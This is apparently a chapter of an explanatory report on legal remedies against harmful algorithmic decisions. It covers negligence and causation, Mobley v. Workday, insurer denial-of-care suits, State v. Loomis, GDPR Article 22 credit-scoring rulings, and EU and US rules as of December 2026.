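A patient who sues for medical negligence generally has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and so caused an injury. Using AI does not change these requirements, but it makes the standard harder to identify. If competent doctors commonly follow a tool, following it is easier to defend, even when it is wrong. The hospital may have to pay for its employees' negligence, and in many places it can also be liable for its own negligence, for example if it installed a model without testing it.

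A claim can fail for lack of proof of causation even when the negligence is obvious. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die if they get antibiotics promptly and 30 die if a missed alert delays treatment. The delay causes 10 deaths per 100 patients, but the chance that prompt treatment would have saved any one of the 30 who died is only one in three. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not caused the death would reject all 30 claims. Some US states avoid this result by allowing compensation for a lost chance of survival.

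### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law raises the question whether a vendor can be liable for its customers' decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour. In 2023 he sued Workday rather than the employers.

Workday argued that the laws in question cover employers and employment agencies, and that it only sells software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, so Workday could be liable as an agent if employers had handed the job of rejecting applicants to Workday, as Mobley alleged.

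Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical vendor whose tool secretly rejects everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers using the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. If the law did not cover the vendor either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin also saw no reason to treat software differently from a person doing the same job, since that would let employers escape the law by automating.

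The case grew in May 2025, when Lin provisionally allowed people over 40 to join a collective age claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Workday said the group could include hundreds of millions of people, and Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through Workday's software in the relevant period. That figure counts applications rather than people and does not show how many an AI feature had scored.

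On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the newer claims. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants elsewhere because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from California. Under that law, Workday would be directly liable for its own part in the decisions, even if its customers were not. Lin also let one applicant argue that the tools screen out people with disabilities through proxies such as medical leave. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, which the plaintiffs had added without permission, and a theory that Workday was liable for using the tools to hire its own staff.

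In July Judge Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal an earlier ruling on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim and that Workday asked Lin in November to break up the group. She will hear that request on 9 March 2027, along with the plaintiffs' request to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability.

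No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. In *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Claims Journal, Workday called the claims false and said that its tools consider only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In its November filings, the company argues that there is no evidence that the tools scored most of the 15,000. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not.

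That last argument is weaker than it sounds. If 8% of older applicants got an interview with the feature off and 4% with it on, the feature would have halved their chances, but almost all of them would describe rejection or silence either way. Testing the claim would require comparing success rates by age, with and without the feature, and Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include age.

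Workday has tested its products for bias, but the plaintiffs suing it are not allowed to see the data. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. A company can therefore investigate whether its product harms people without giving those people the evidence. Removing the privilege might not help them, though, if companies responded by testing less.

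### Health insurers and denied care

US patients have also sued insurers over algorithms that allegedly helped to deny them care. A suit filed in Minnesota in November 2023 concerns a UnitedHealth subsidiary's tool, nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to stop paying for older people's nursing care. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides planning and is not used to make coverage decisions.

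In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contract, because its policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. This narrowed the dispute to whether the staff and physicians had made them. The judge did not find that they had failed to do so, or that the tool was inaccurate.

News reports often repeat the plaintiffs' claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. The complaint bases this figure on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and also alleges that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The reversals would be good evidence that those 180 denials were wrong, but weak evidence about the 99,800 that nobody appealed, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. The low appeal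 rate is also troubling because it means that a wrong denial usually stands.

A separate suit alleges that the insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to let its doctors reject claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna says that PxDx is a simple code-matching tool, not AI, and that it speeds up payment. If the allegation is true, the doctors who signed the denials could not have meaningfully reviewed the claims, whether or not PxDx counts as AI.

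### Contesting a score

Compensation comes after the harm, whereas a right to contest a decision may prevent it, but only if the person affected can find out what the decision was based on.

In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison for offences connected with a drive-by shooting, after seeing COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk of reoffending. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the scores because the company that developed COMPAS kept the formula secret. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's Supreme Court replied that he could check his questionnaire answers and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court allowed judges to consider the scores if they did not treat them as decisive, and required a written warning about the scores' limits, including that they describe groups rather than individuals.

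Checking the answers would reveal a wrong age or someone else's conviction, but not whether the formula gave youth too much weight. A rule against letting the score decide a sentence is also hard to enforce, because a judge who relies heavily on the score can still list other reasons.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but the person can usually still insist on human intervention and contest the decision.

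A company could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by calculating a score and leaving the decision to another company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. After a lender turned down one applicant, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA would not disclose how it had weighted the information it used, and said that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score because it had not calculated it.

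In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Like Lin, the court saw that a person could be left with no remedy if the company that made the score and the company that used it could each blame the other. In a 2025 case involving the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet, the Court of Justice added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data, and that a court or regulator must weigh any claim of trade secrecy.

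Loomis would probably have learned more under these rulings, but a sentence that a judge decides after a hearing is not solely automated. The Dutch parents have a better case that their decisions were, because the authorities suspended their payments when the model selected them, before a civil servant had looked into their cases.

A right to contest a decision is of little use to people who do not know that software was involved. This may be one reason there are few lawsuits over hiring tools, according to experts cited in the Reuters story in Claims Journal. EFF, a digital rights group, argues in *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) for transparency and due process whenever algorithmic systems affect people's rights, and for a higher standard when governments use them.

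### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. Developers must manage risks, examine their data for bias and design the system so that people can oversee it, while deployers must assign competent people to oversee it. *AI Act Documents*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists emergency patient triage, credit scoring and health insurance pricing among the high-risk uses. A summary by the software consultancy INNOQ adds recruitment, eligibility for public benefits, predictions of reoffending and tools that help courts determine facts or law.

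These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start for most listed uses in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, citing late technical standards. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

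Under the EU AI Act, the Dutch benefits model would have been high-risk. The tax authorities would have had to check it for bias, and the civil servants who could not see why a parent had a high score would have had to be given enough information to interpret it. The Act would not have stopped the authorities from reclaiming a parent's entire benefit over a missing signature. It would probably not have covered Robodebt, because its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people.

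The same regulation lets both developers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A European hospital could use this provision to repeat the comparison that revealed bias in the care management score.

New EU product liability rules apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and they treat software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively hard to prove. If a European user were poisoned like the man who ate sodium bromide, a court might order the company to disclose the conversation logs, and the dispute would be about whether an answer without a health warning was defective.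 The rules cover death, injury, and damage to property or personal data. They do not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so they would not help a rejected job applicant or a client whose lawyer had cited invented cases.

The United States has no comparable federal law. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but postponed it the following year. As passed, it required organizations that used AI for decisions in areas such as hiring to tell people the main reasons for an adverse decision and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. An applicant like Mobley would have learned why he was rejected without having to sue, but only the state's attorney general could have enforced the law.

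In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The order did not repeal the employment statutes, and private plaintiffs can still use them, as the Workday case shows. The order matters more in healthcare, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, the civil rights law that covers race discrimination by organisations receiving federal money, including most hospitals. Patients passed over because of the care management score would have to rely on a federal agency to act under Title VI.

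US rules on clinical software depend partly on human review. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance, saying it would not enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation. A sepsis alert that showed a nurse only a number would not meet the independent review condition. A tool that showed its reasons might meet it, even though biased predictions still misled clinicians who could see an explanation in a study by Jabbour and colleagues.
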